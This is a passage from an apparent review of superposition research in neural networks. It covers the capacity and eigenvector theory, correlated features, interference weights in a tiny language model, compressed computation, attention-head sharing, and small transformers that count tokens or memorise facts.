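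This loss squares every inner product, so a negative overlap raises it as much as a positive one of the same size. Sharing therefore does not depend on the ReLU removing negative cross-talk, and this strengthens the case that sparsity itself encourages sharing. The number 3 is less general, because the calculation assumes independent, centred features and this loss. Scherlis and colleagues still found similarly shaped diagrams when they trained their model with ReLU and with GELU, a smoother activation function.

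The geometry was different, however. The features that shared dimensions in the quadratic model formed one large group instead of many small polygons.

### What the spectral theory adds

The small polygons and the large group are two cases of one structure. Scherlis and colleagues proved that whenever the capacities add up to the full m, the directions split into mutually perpendicular groups, each covering its subspace evenly. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, reached this structure through the matrix

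F = WWᵀ = Σᵢ wᵢwᵢᵀ

which, unlike a table of inner products, does not depend on the order in which one lists the features. When W has full rank, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴/(wᵢᵀFwᵢ) ≤ wᵢᵀF⁻¹wᵢ

and the right-hand sides sum to exactly m. If the capacities also sum to m, equality must hold for every feature, which requires each wᵢ to be an eigenvector of F. Directions with different eigenvalues are perpendicular, and a feature's capacity is its squared length divided by its eigenvalue. Unit directions in a triangle have the eigenvalue 3/2 and those in an opposite pair have 2, which gives back the capacities of 2/3 and 1/2.

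Ivanov and colleagues also tested the premise in 3,200 training runs of the toy autoencoder, each with 1,024 features. The capacities summed to nearly m throughout, with slight deviations at high sparsity. They have checked this only in toy models. The eigenvalues also don't fully determine how the directions are arranged. Any 2m unit directions that cover m dimensions evenly have the single eigenvalue 2, whether or not they form opposite pairs, so telling these cases apart requires the inner products as well.

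### What correlation changes

Features of real text are not independent. Elhage and colleagues tried sets of features that always switched on together, with values drawn independently. The networks placed these features at right angles where there was room and side by side where there was not. When features were too dense for that, the networks merged each correlated pair into a single direction that represented their sum. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions. In a network with two correlated sets of ten features in ten dimensions, directions overlapped between the sets but were nearly perpendicular within each set, so features that were often active together hardly interfered.

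Correlation between inputs also makes the arrangement of features more repeatable. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares ten networks per condition, each storing 30 classes in 10 dimensions, by correlating the angles between the same pairs of classes across networks. The average correlation between networks was 0.17 for uncorrelated inputs, 0.26 for inputs correlated in pairs and 0.88 for globally correlated inputs. Structure in the data therefore largely determines which features share dimensions, and without it the arrangement is largely a matter of chance.

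Prieto and colleagues showed that overlap between correlated features can even help. Suppose two features always have the same value f, and the network stores both in one dimension with w₁ = w₂ = 1/√2. Then h = √2·f, and projecting onto either direction returns f. Half of each reading comes from the feature itself and half from its partner. More generally, if the centred feature values vary in at most m independent ways, the cross-talk on feature i in the best linear network is exactly (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)fᵢ. The feature itself contributes ‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ to its reading, and the cross-talk supplies the rest. In the 2022 experiments, the values of correlated features were independent, so one feature's value could not help reconstruct another's.

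To test this on real text, Prieto and colleagues trained the ReLU autoencoder on records of which of 10,000 common words appeared in each Wikipedia passage. The directions for the months formed a circle, because neighbouring months tend to occur together. A linear readout recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, although no two of their directions were perpendicular. The autoencoder reconstructed the word "Beatles" with an R² above 0.5 on real passages, but near zero when it was the only active input. In 81 per cent of the passages containing the word, the surrounding words improved its reconstruction. Cross-talk could also harm the same feature by producing false readings in similar passages that lacked the word, but the negative bias and the ReLU suppressed them.

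Tight compression and weight decay, a training rule that continually shrinks the weights, both favour this use of overlap. Filtering out cross-talk requires each represented feature to have a direction of length about 1, so the squared lengths add up to roughly d. Using correlations requires the squared lengths to add up to only m. With 12 artificial features whose correlations form a cycle, the directions lay on a circle when there were fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions they formed opposite pairs, and with 12 each feature had its own dimension. Prieto and colleagues do not fully explain when training favours each strategy, and their analysis covers only autoencoders with tied weights. It does show that the amount of overlap in a code is a poor guide to how much error the overlap causes unless one also knows which features occur together.

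### Mixing by accident

Neurons can also respond to several features when the network has at least as many neurons as features. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) studied this case in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* The random starting weights can, by chance, favour the same neuron for more than one feature, and training can then reinforce the overlap. Both noise in the neurons and regularisation that encourages sparse activations can cause this. The paper calls the result incidental polysemanticity and presents it as compatible with the usual explanation, a shortage of neurons.

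Chance overlaps between features become rarer only slowly as neurons are added. If 100 features were each assigned at random to one of 1,000 neurons, about five pairs would share a neuron. Two sparse features that shared a neuron with opposite signs would form an opposite pair and could meet both conditions for superposition, because the definition describes the code and not why training produced it.

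The clearest evidence for a shortage of dimensions is a readout that recovers more than m features from m dimensions. Accidental mixing cannot fully explain the sharing in that case, because no arrangement could have given each feature its own dimension. Where the features are known, another test is to widen the network. Sharing caused by a shortage should disappear once there are as many dimensions as features, while accidental mixing should persist and decline gradually. A third test is to remove the regularisation or the noise and retrain.

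Comparing networks trained from different random starts is less conclusive. If the same features share dimensions in every run, that is evidence that the sharing is not accidental. But variation between runs does not prove that it is accidental, because groupings also vary when networks have more features than dimensions and are trained on uncorrelated inputs.

Incidental polysemanticity matters less for the residual stream than for MLP neurons. In a discussion of the work, Lecomte noted that without the penalty on activations the space becomes rotationally symmetric, so the angles between features matter rather than single neurons. The residual stream already has this symmetry, apart from small effects of normalisation and training. Incidental polysemanticity makes polysemantic neurons weaker evidence of a shortage of dimensions, but it does not explain how a stream could hold more recoverable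 features than it has dimensions.

### The link to scaling laws

A language model's loss falls roughly as a power of its number of parameters. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, proposed that superposition is part of the reason. They trained the toy autoencoder on features of unequal frequency and used weight decay to control how many it stored. Ordinary weight decay led to weak superposition, in which the network represents the most frequent features and drops the others. A modified rule that pushes every direction towards length 1 led to strong superposition, in which the network represents all the features in overlapping directions.

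Under weak superposition, the loss is proportional to the total frequency of the dropped features. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, and the network keeps the top m, the loss falls as 1/m^(α−1). With α = 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by only 13 per cent. The loss follows a power law only if the frequencies do.

Under strong superposition, the loss comes from overlap between feature directions. The squared overlap between typical directions is about 1/m, so doubling the width m halves the loss, largely regardless of the feature frequencies unless their distribution is very steep. In the experiments, loss fell as a power of width, with an exponent close to the larger of 1 and 2(α − 1), where α measures the steepness of the distribution. The exponent therefore rose above 1 once α passed 1.5. Liu and colleagues observed this rule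 and explained its two extremes, but did not derive it.

They then examined four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, treating each vocabulary token as a feature and each row of the unembedding matrix as its direction. Token frequencies had an α near 1, and the mean squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m. After allowing for loss that does not depend on model size, they fitted a width exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. They inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 for DeepMind's Chinchilla models from published results. Both exponents are close to the predicted value of 1, but about two error margins below it.

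The fit is consistent with strong superposition but does not establish it as the cause. Random directions overlap about as much, so the measured overlap does not show that training arranged the model's directions. Weak superposition could also produce an exponent of 0.9 if feature frequencies had an α of 1.9. Token frequencies do not fit this explanation, but the frequencies of the features inside the model are unknown and cannot be read from the unembedding matrix.

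Depth is a further complication, because wider models usually have more layers too. Liu and colleagues say they do not know how much loss comes from the processing in those layers, but suggest that this part would shrink at a similar rate if depth and width are well balanced. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, compared 152 combinations of depth and width at 12 parameter budgets. A transformer's parameter count grows roughly as depth times width squared, so at a fixed budget extra width means fewer layers. The best depth grew as about the 0.46 power of the parameter count, which suggests that width alone does not determine the loss. Shi and colleagues propose testing more directly whether measured interference predicts how the loss changes when the width or the feature statistics change.

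## How layers write to and read from shared dimensions

The toy autoencoder writes its features once and reads them once. In a transformer, every layer reads from the residual stream and adds to it, so all communication between layers passes through the same dimensions. Overlap between features therefore affects both the stored values and the connections between components.

Components can avoid interfering with one another by writing to separate subspaces, as Elhage and colleagues pointed out in 2021. An attention head writes to a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions. A narrow model soon runs out of dimensions to divide this way. If the stream has 256 dimensions and four heads each write to a separate 64, none are left for the token embeddings or the MLP layer. Whatever a component writes also stays in the stream until another component subtracts it. Elhage and colleagues found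 some MLP neurons that may do this. They write a direction nearly opposite to the one they read, which would delete what they read from the stream.

### Virtual weights

Suppose one component, j, writes along the direction wⱼ, and a later component, i, takes the inner product of the stream with vᵢ. Each unit of activity in j then changes the input of i by

Uᵢⱼ = vᵢ·wⱼ

Elhage and colleagues called this number a virtual weight. The matrix of virtual weights between two layers is the later layer's input matrix times the earlier layer's output matrix. Apart from the rescaling from normalisation, it gives the earlier layer's direct effect on the later one, however many layers lie between them.

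The product passes through the m dimensions of the stream, so its rank is at most m. In a stream of 256 dimensions, the table for the direct path from 4,096 tokens to 4,096 logits has 16.8 million entries, but its rank is at most 256, so about 2 million numbers determine it. Training therefore cannot set each entry separately. If training strengthens the connection from j to i by adding a little of vᵢ to wⱼ, it also changes the connection from j to every other component whose reading direction overlaps with vᵢ.

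Three features 120 degrees apart in a plane show the effect. To pass each feature on unchanged, a circuit needs a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which has rank 3. The plane allows only rank 2, and the actual table has −1/2 in every off-diagonal place. These entries connect each feature to two unrelated ones.

Knowing the true features does not remove the problem. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) described the weights between features as being in superposition themselves. Let A be the table of weights that would connect source features to target features if each feature had its own dimension. With unit directions aⱼ for the sources and bᵢ for the targets, one can compress the table into the matrix W = Σ Aᵢⱼ bᵢaⱼᵀ. Reading the weight from j to i back out gives

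bᵢᵀWaⱼ = Σₖₗ Aₖₗ (bᵢ·bₖ)(aⱼ·aₗ)

The term with k = i and l = j is the intended weight. Every other weight also contributes, scaled by the product of two overlaps. If different features overlap by 0.06, a weight that shares a source or a target with the intended one contributes 6 per cent of its size, and the far more numerous weights that share neither contribute 0.36 per cent of theirs.

### Interference weights in a toy model

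Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, interpret the 2022 autoencoder as a circuit that passes each feature to the output, with the entries of U = WᵀW as its virtual weights. They gave it 100 features and 20 dimensions, with each feature active on 2 per cent of inputs. The ideal U is again the identity matrix, but with 20 dimensions U has rank at most 20. If a matrix of that rank has ones on its diagonal, the root mean square of its 9,900 other entries is at least 0.2.

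Olah and colleagues proposed two definitions of an interference weight. Under the first, interference is the observed virtual weight minus the ideal one. Under the second, a virtual weight is interference if setting it to zero lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged. The two definitions can give different results. If the ideal weight is 1 and the network has shrunk it to 0.8, the interference is −0.2 under the first definition, but the whole weight is real under the second because setting it to zero would raise the loss.

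They then trained a second network from a different random start and compared the two tables. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were independent of those in the other. Researchers at Anthropic had seen a similar pattern earlier, when they compared the weights from features to logits in two one-layer language models. That similarity is part of the evidence that interference weights occur in real models.

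In this toy model, ignoring small weights could remove most of the interference. This is harder in real models, because useful and useless weights overlap in size. Olah and colleagues reproduced the overlap in a network that represents 128 features in 16 dimensions. The network uses separate matrices for writing and reading, and approximates ReLU(Af + v) for a random sparse matrix A. However, they did not find a version that kept all the realistic behaviour when trained to convergence.

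Testing every weight against the loss takes too much compute in a large model, so the researchers also tried scores that are faster to calculate, such as a weight's average effect on its target. These scores did much better when judged by how much of the loss reduction they captured than by how many real weights they found. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) later tested a learned scoring method on a toy model of the same kind with a 128 × 128 table. Keeping only the highest-scoring virtual weights gave a lower loss than the full network, which confirms that some of the removed weights were increasing the loss.

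The toy also casts doubt on the compression formula. Suppose a circuit must double each of two features, and the network stores them in opposite directions in one dimension. The formula adds the two contributions to get a weight of 4, but the correct weight is 2 because the same multiplication doubles both features. Olah and colleagues concluded that shared weights may behave more like a maximum than a sum. If so, methods that recover the ideal weights by assuming a linear compression would fail. Olah and colleagues described all these findings as very preliminary.

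### A language model expanded into its virtual weights

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson at Anthropic looked for interference weights in a trained transformer. Their one-layer model has four attention heads of 64 dimensions each and an MLP of 1,024 neurons. They trained it on about 98 million tokens of English text and code. Because the model has no normalisation, every path through it is a fixed product of matrices, except for the attention pattern and the MLP's nonlinearity.

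Tokens and logits already have an obvious meaning, but the MLP neurons tend to be polysemantic. Turner and colleagues therefore replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder, a second network trained to predict the layer's output from its input through a larger set of sparsely active features. Theirs has 4,096 features, and they carry its remaining error along as an unscored correction. They then multiplied out every connection between the 4,096 tokens, 1,024 positions, 4,096 features and 4,096 logits:

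| Family | What it connects | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens → logits | Current token or position to output scores | 21.0 million |
| Tokens → features | Current token or position to transcoder features | 21.0 million |
| Features → logits | Transcoder features to output scores | 16.8 million |
| Tokens → heads → logits | Attended token or position to output scores, for each head | 83.9 million |
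| Tokens → heads → features | Attended token or position to transcoder features, for each head | 83.9 million |
| Query–key | Pairs of tokens or positions to attention scores, for each head | 104.9 million |

The total is about 331 million, over 100 times the model's 2.9 million parameters. Turner and colleagues count a virtual weight as interference if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour, and they measure irrelevance and harm separately.

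Effectiveness measures how much a weight changes the model's output probabilities, for better or worse. It estimates the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the outputs with and without the weight. For a weight w that leads to logit j, it is

effectiveness = ½ w² · E[s² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)]

where s is the activity of the source, pⱼ is the probability the model gives to token j, and E is the average over the data. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if its target is never a plausible next token when its source is active.

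Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when one removes the weight:

helpfulness = E[log(1 − pⱼ(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw·1ⱼ]

Here 1ⱼ equals 1 when j is the true next token and 0 otherwise. A positive value means the weight improves predictions. The measurement needs a lot of data, because most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others.

### From "IN" to "utions"

In the ACETYLCHOLINE example, the model predicts the final "E" from the token "IN". The largest virtual weight on the direct path from "IN" leads to the token "utions". Because "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, the second term of the helpfulness formula is always zero. The first term is negative whenever w is positive, so removing the weight always lowers the loss.

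The damage is small, because other paths keep the probability of "utions" low after "IN". The weight's effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted these weights by effectiveness, "utions" fell from the top of the list and the upper-case continuations rose, with "T" first and "E" second.

This is strong evidence for interference. Removing the weight alone does not raise the loss, as it would if the weight offset something elsewhere in the model. A badly fitted transcoder can't explain the weight either, because the direct path runs from tokens to logits without passing through one. If training had set each entry in this table separately, there would have been no reason for this one to be large.

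Large weights are not always misleading. For a transcoder feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights were helpful and led to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. For a feature that responds to the ends of French words, the largest weights led to Arabic-script tokens. Sorting by effectiveness moved those weights down the list but left several harmful weights among the helpful ones.

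Another feature is active mainly on line breaks in lists of code declarations. Attention to code tokens activates it, and negative weights from other whitespace tokens stop it from activating on them. Its largest incoming weights come from positions in the text, but the position inputs on the direct path nearly cancel those arriving through attention. The largest remainder is only about 30 per cent of what the feature needs to activate, so the largest weights alone would wrongly suggest that it detects position.

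### What remains after pruning

Turner and colleagues removed virtual weights from least to most effective and measured the loss on held-out text. The full model's loss is 3.38 nats (natural-log units) per token, compared with 8.32 for guessing uniformly.

| Virtual weights removed | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.00015 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

Removing the smallest weights first did much worse at every level. Fifteen per cent of the table is still about 50 million weights. Performance suffered badly when only 1 per cent remained, which is roughly the number of parameters in the original transformer.

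A better score would probably not help much. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6 per cent had positive average helpfulness, and about an eighth had no effect at all. Measurement noise around zero would also make about half the values positive, so the 47.6 per cent alone is weak evidence. But even counting only the weights whose confidence intervals excluded zero, tens of per cent were helpful. The helpful weights' total effect on the loss in the sample was about 13 times that of the harmful ones.

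Most of the benefit comes from a small share of the weights. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 2.4 per cent of the table would preserve 90 per cent of the summed helpfulness, and keeping 13.6 per cent would preserve 99 per cent. Even 2.4 per cent is about 8 million weights. These sums come from removing weights one at a time, and removing many together could have a different effect.

They conclude that the units they chose are a larger obstacle than interference. The same computation can need many weights in one set of units and few in another. Suppose 100 tokens that end words each raise the scores of the same 100 tokens that begin words. This rule takes 10,000 weights if each pair of tokens is connected directly, and deleting interference would remove none of them because they are all helpful. The rule takes only 200 weights with one intermediate unit for "a word has just ended".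 The transcoder also contains several polysemantic features, and the four heads probably each do several jobs.

The weights with the largest effects were overwhelmingly helpful, and within each family the most effective of them had at least ten times the effect of any harmful weight. This suggests that training removes interference where it would be harmful and leaves it in place elsewhere. It also means that shared dimensions can fill a model's connections with noise without seriously damaging its predictions.

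Researchers have fewer ways to check larger models. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, many virtual weights connect features that were never active together across millions of tokens. Researchers can reduce the weights between features that are rarely active together, but *Circuit Insights* (2025) notes that the adjusted weights can differ greatly from the originals and depend on the dataset.

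Another option is to prevent the connections from forming. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) trained transformers in which nearly all weights are zero, so each neuron can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the stream. The circuits for particular tasks became simpler, but the models were less capable. Turner and colleagues cite a replication in which such circuits were small and readable but did not always reflect what the model computed.

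### Computing new features

Interference weights affect how cleanly a layer can pass on existing features. Layers also compute new features, which takes much more width than storing them. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves a lower bound for features that are either present or absent. The network receives a sparse set of input features and must output d′ new ones, each the AND of a chosen pair of inputs. Both inputs and outputs share dimensions.

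The proof relies on a counting argument. One architecture must handle every ordering of the d′ outputs, with only its parameters changing. There are d′! orderings, so the parameters must carry at least log₂(d′!) bits, which is roughly d′ log₂ d′. The number of bits that a fixed number of m × m matrices can hold at a fixed precision is proportional to m², so the width m must be at least of order √(d′ log d′). Adler and Shavit extended the argument to networks that make some errors, and constructed networks that come within a factor of about √(log d′) of the bound.

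For a million outputs, the orderings require about 18.5 million bits, so a network with a single square matrix of 8-bit weights would need a width of at least 1,520. In general, m neurons can compute at most about m²/log m features under these assumptions, whereas m dimensions can store exponentially many sparse features.

The bound applies to an architecture that must be able to perform any task in the family, as Shi and colleagues stress. A network built for one fixed task may need less. In a construction by Hänni and colleagues, each neuron receives a random subset of the inputs and a bias of −1, so it activates when at least two of its inputs are present. Averaging the neurons connected to both members of a pair gives an estimate of their AND. This yields every pairwise AND of d inputs at a width of order √d, up to logarithmic factors, even when the inputs themselves share dimensions.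 The Adler–Shavit formula would suggest far more neurons for d(d − 1)/2 outputs, but the two results do not conflict because the list of outputs in this construction is fixed.

*Compressed Computation* (2025) takes the gap between storage and computation as a sign that models face strong pressure to compute with as few neurons as possible. The pressure is plausible, but bounds and constructions don't show that training finds solutions that use so few neurons.

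### The dispute over compressed computation

In one apparent example from 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. A network that computed 50 outputs perfectly and ignored the rest would have a loss of 1/12 per feature, after adjusting for how often features are active. The trained network had a lower loss, which suggested that its neurons were computing more than 50 of the functions.

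Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to interference in the residual stream. The network embedded its 100 inputs x in 1,000 dimensions along random directions, and a direct path carried them to the output, where the target was ReLU(x) + x. Because the random directions overlapped slightly, the direct path returned a slightly mixed version of x. The MLP was therefore really learning

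ReLU(x) + Mx

where M is the difference between x and what the direct path delivered, written as a matrix. When Bhagat and colleagues removed M, the advantage disappeared. A network trained with M also fell back to the ordinary loss as soon as they continued its training without it. Over a range of small values, a larger M gave a greater advantage. They did not fully explain the trained solution, but the comparison shows that the original result depended on the accidental mixing.

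Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, then removed the mixing and changed the loss. With squared error, the network still computed half the functions and ignored the others. With the fourth power of the error, it computed all 100 about equally well, and its loss was about 1/28 of what it would be if it ignored half of them. Powers of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 also spread the error evenly. A higher power reduces the contribution of small errors to the loss relative to large ones. An error of 0.1 adds 0.01 when squared but 0.0001 when raised to the fourth power, while an error of 1 adds 1 either way. Slight interference on many outputs then adds less to the loss than ignoring some of them.

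In the solution Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found, each feature activates its own combination of five to seven neurons, and each neuron takes part in 10 to 12 combinations. The output layer identifies each feature by its combination. To test this, they took the activation values that one feature produced and placed them on another feature's neurons. In every pair tested, the second feature then had the strongest output. Given the combinations, a description with only three numbers came within 13 per cent of the trained network's loss.

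This is good evidence that training can produce computation in superposition. It also shows that the outcome depends heavily on the objective, since the toy autoencoder shares dimensions under squared error while this network does not. Language models train on another loss, so neither result is direct evidence of what their MLP layers do.

### Attention heads that share work

Transformers might also spread a single pattern over several attention heads. One head cannot handle both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" without errors, because it copies the same vector in both cases. In May 2023, Anthropic trained small one-layer transformers on artificial patterns of this type. When there were more patterns than heads, the models spread each pattern over at least two heads, which Anthropic called attention-head superposition.

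Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* corrected the interpretation. Two ordinary heads can represent a large number of these patterns with zero loss. Suppose the model should predict 4 after "0 … 1" and 5 after "0 … 2". The first head attends to the current token and raises the logit of the matching answer, 4 for a 1 and 5 for a 2, whether or not a 0 came earlier. If there is an earlier 0, the second head attends to it and writes nothing. Otherwise, it attends to the current token and writes the exact opposite of the first head's output, so the two cancel.

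Together the heads compute "if 0 is present, give this answer", with no interference error. In trained models the two roles are less clearly divided, because each head takes both roles for different patterns. The researchers were no longer certain that "superposition" was the right word. The original argument had assumed that each pattern was a separate item that needed its own head. But a computation spread over several heads can be an exact algorithm that nobody has recognised yet.

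A later toy from Anthropic, published in January 2024, avoids this ambiguity by fixing the true units in advance. The researchers generated five attention heads, each with its own attention pattern Aᵢ and its own matrix Bᵢ for what it copies, and trained a model to reproduce their combined output with two heads. The model learned how much each true head contributes to each of the two, and it had to use the same proportions for the patterns and for the copying matrices. If uᵢ is the pair of proportions for true head i, the two heads produce

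Σᵢⱼ (uᵢ·uⱼ) AᵢBⱼx

The terms with i = j are the wanted outputs. In the other terms, the model attends where one head would attend but copies what another would copy, and the size of this error depends on the overlap between uᵢ and uⱼ. The same cross-talk arises between feature directions, and the learned arrangement closely resembled the geometry of the 2022 toy models. The sharing mostly disappeared when the copying matrices were dense, just as features stop sharing dimensions when they are active too often. However, the model was given the five attention patterns. A real head has to compute its pattern from queries and keys, and the toy model does not show that two heads could form the required mixtures.

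In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for the same kind of sharing in an 18-layer transformer. They trained a 100,000-feature replacement for an attention layer, in which each feature could use any weighted mixture of the layer's attention patterns. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. The restricted features also linked seemingly unrelated tokens more often. In a separate test on layers 4 and 10, one sparse autoencoder trained on both layers needed about half as many active latents as two trained separately, which suggests that some features extend across layers.

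Jermyn and colleagues regarded the single-head comparison as moderate evidence for attention superposition. The comparison shows that single heads are poor units for describing the layer, but single-head features would also fit badly if heads cooperated exactly, as the two in the corrected toy model do. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing why each head attends where it does, which Jermyn and colleagues name as their largest unsolved problem.

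## What happens when small transformers are given too few dimensions

Testing the superposition hypothesis on a trained transformer requires knowing which features the residual stream needs to hold and then changing the stream's width. Nobody has a full list of the features in the one-layer language model with 256 dimensions, but for very simple tasks researchers can work out most of the list in advance. When the stream is too narrow for the task, the hypothesis predicts that sparse features will overlap but stay readable, and that the least useful ones will disappear.

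### Compressing a compiled program

In 2023, researchers at DeepMind built a transformer whose features they knew in advance. Their compiler, Tracr, converts a short program into transformer weights and gives each variable its own perpendicular directions in the residual stream. A numerical variable gets one direction, with its value as the coefficient, and a categorical variable gets one direction for each possible value. This uses far more dimensions than the program needs, so the researchers trained a single matrix to compress the stream. They left the compiled weights unchanged and penalised any difference from the original in the final output or in the output of each layer.

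One of the programs computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. After compression, the variables that matter to this calculation stayed largely separate, while less useful ones overlapped or disappeared, as in the toy autoencoder. A compressed sorting program gave nearly correct outputs, but its layers wrote different vectors from those of the compiled version. A compressed transformer can therefore give the right answers without using the original method, even when training changes only how the features are packed. Researchers can use Tracr to see which features survive compression, but not which features a transformer would learn on its own.

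### Two ways to count

In *Counting in Small Transformers*, Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024) left that choice to training. At each position in a sequence, their models output how many times that position's token occurs in the whole sequence. For A B D D B B, the correct output is 1 3 2 2 3 3. Each model has one attention head and one MLP layer, and receives no information about position. The main experiments used 32 possible tokens and sequences of length 10. The researchers trained five models for each combination of 14 stream widths and 14 numbers of MLP neurons, both ranging from 1 to 128.

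They found two mechanisms that solve the task. In relation-based counting, attention compares the current token with all the others. Suppose every token has a unit direction perpendicular to the rest, and each sequence begins with a marker whose vector is the sum of all 32. Suppose also that the attention weights are plain inner products, without the softmax that normally makes them sum to one. The current token then gives a weight of 1 to each copy of itself and to the marker, and 0 to everything else. Along the marker's direction, the stream reads

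32 + count + 1

whichever token is being counted. The 32 comes from the marker, and the final 1 from the current token's own embedding. A single MLP neuron can read the answer from this one direction.

Inventory-based counting gives every position the same average of the whole sequence, without comparing tokens. The MLP has one neuron for each token in the vocabulary, so it needs at least 32 neurons. At a B in the example, the neuron for B receives 3/6 from the average and 1 from the current token's embedding, and a bias of −1 leaves 1/2. The neuron for D receives 2/6 − 1, which the ReLU sets to zero. Only the current token's neuron is active, and its value gives the count.

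Trained models followed this division when the stream had at least 32 dimensions. Models with either unnormalised attention or a start marker came close to 100 per cent accuracy with a single neuron. When Behrens and colleagues replaced attention with fixed mixing weights, the models needed about 32 neurons. Models with ordinary softmax attention and no marker also needed about 32. Softmax weights always sum to one, so a direction that all tokens share receives the same total on every input and cannot record a count. A marker solves this because its share of the attention shrinks as the count grows. In one construction for 10-token sequences, the share falls from 19 per cent for a token that occurs once to 13 per cent for one that occurs five times.

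To check the mechanisms, Behrens and colleagues fed artificial mixtures of embeddings to the trained MLP layers. In a model with a marker and two neurons, the predicted count followed the marker's share of the mixture, regardless of the other tokens. In a model with fixed mixing, it mainly followed the coefficient of the token being counted. These tests are good evidence that the trained models count in the same general way as the constructions, although their weights did not match exactly.

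### Counting with fewer dimensions than tokens

Below 32 dimensions the token directions have to overlap, so other tokens contribute to the count. Narrow models tended to count too high. However, a count is a whole number, so a small error does no harm. Let M be the largest overlap between two token directions, and L the length of the sequence. With fixed mixing, the other tokens shift the reading for a token that occurs k times by at most (L − k)M, measured in counts. The readings for k and k + 1 stay apart if

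k + (L − k)M < k + 1 − (L − k − 1)M

This condition is hardest to satisfy at k = 1, where it requires M < 1/(2L − 3), which is 1/17 for sequences of length 10. The Welch bound then gives the narrowest residual stream in which 32 directions could overlap that little.

| Mixing | MLP neurons | Overlap must be below | Sufficient width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 32 | 1/17 | 29 |
| Attention without softmax | 1 | about 1/17 | 30 |
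| Attention without softmax | 32 | 1/3 | 8 |
| Softmax attention with a start marker | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Softmax attention without a marker | 32 | 1 | 8 |

The first three widths depend on a set of directions that meets the Welch bound exactly, and such a set may not exist. Behrens and colleagues could not find one for 29 or 30 dimensions. For the third case, they built a working model with 12 dimensions, in which the largest overlap was 0.299.

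With 32 neurons, attention without softmax tolerates more overlap because each unwanted contribution is multiplied by the overlap twice, once in the attention weight and once in the MLP's reading. An overlap of 0.3 therefore causes an error of only 0.09. The squared overlap is never negative, so the interference can only raise the count, which fits the narrow models' errors.

Softmax helps even more, because if the model scales up its attention scores, the weights on all other tokens shrink towards zero, and tokens only need directions that are different enough. Writing each token's number in binary takes six dimensions for 32 tokens, and counting takes two more. Behrens and colleagues found that this total was close to the smallest width at which training reached a solution.

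Every row of the table uses the same 32 tokens, but the sufficient width ranges from 8 to 30. The width depends on how many features have to be separated at once, not just on how many there are. With fixed mixing, the MLP has to pick out one token from a sum of up to ten. Softmax attention compares tokens before they are added together, when each position holds only one.

In principle, four dimensions are enough for softmax attention with a marker. The tokens then lie along an arc in two dimensions, and the closest two of 31 tokens have an overlap of 0.9995. Telling them apart requires very large attention scores and very precise arithmetic. Behrens and colleagues could write such a model by hand, but training never produced one. Reducing the number of dimensions can also change the type of encoding a network uses, as Csordás and colleagues found in recurrent networks.

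Training improved the token directions. When Behrens and colleagues froze the embeddings at random values, models with fewer than 32 dimensions were clearly less accurate, especially those with softmax and a marker. Random directions may still be nearly as good as any for keeping average overlap low.

These results come closer to prediction than most work on small transformers. Behrens and colleagues devised the constructions to explain accuracies they had already measured with a vocabulary of 32 tokens and sequences of length 10, so the theory partly redescribes those measurements. When they tried other settings, the theory largely held for vocabularies of 15 and 64 tokens and for short sequences. With sequences of length 30, models without softmax did far worse than the constructions show is possible, perhaps because they were harder to train. The widths in the table are sufficient but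 not necessarily minimal, so a narrower model that worked would not contradict them. When a model has enough neurons for both mechanisms, the study doesn't determine which one it learns.

### Memorising random facts

In 2026, researchers trained one-layer transformers on facts that each pair two input tokens with a randomly chosen label. Unlike counting, this task has no rule to learn, so a model can only memorise the facts. The researchers switched the parts of the transformer on and off in every combination and searched for the largest number of facts that each version could learn perfectly.

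Adding the MLP layer had the largest effect, raising the number of facts by 60 to 373 per cent, depending on which other parts were present. Normalisation raised the number by 79 to 174 per cent in models without an MLP, but by at most 42 per cent in models with one. Both are nonlinear, so they may partly serve the same function.

The models did not need attention. They give their answer at the second token, so they need information about the first token there. The researchers could provide it by giving every token two embeddings, one for each position, and adding the vectors for the two tokens. Models with this plain sum usually learned at least 7.8 per cent more facts than models whose attention weights were fixed and equal, which in turn learned up to 39 per cent more than models with ordinary attention. The three types did about equally well, at around 208 facts, only when they had neither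 an MLP nor normalisation.

The reason is that equal attention weights already produce a sum. Apart from position terms, the stream at the second token is

h = M₁a + M₂b

where a and b are the embeddings of the two tokens and M₁ and M₂ are fixed matrices. Two separate embedding tables can produce any such sum and many others. Ordinary attention can also do everything that equal weights can, so its lower score must come from difficulty in training.

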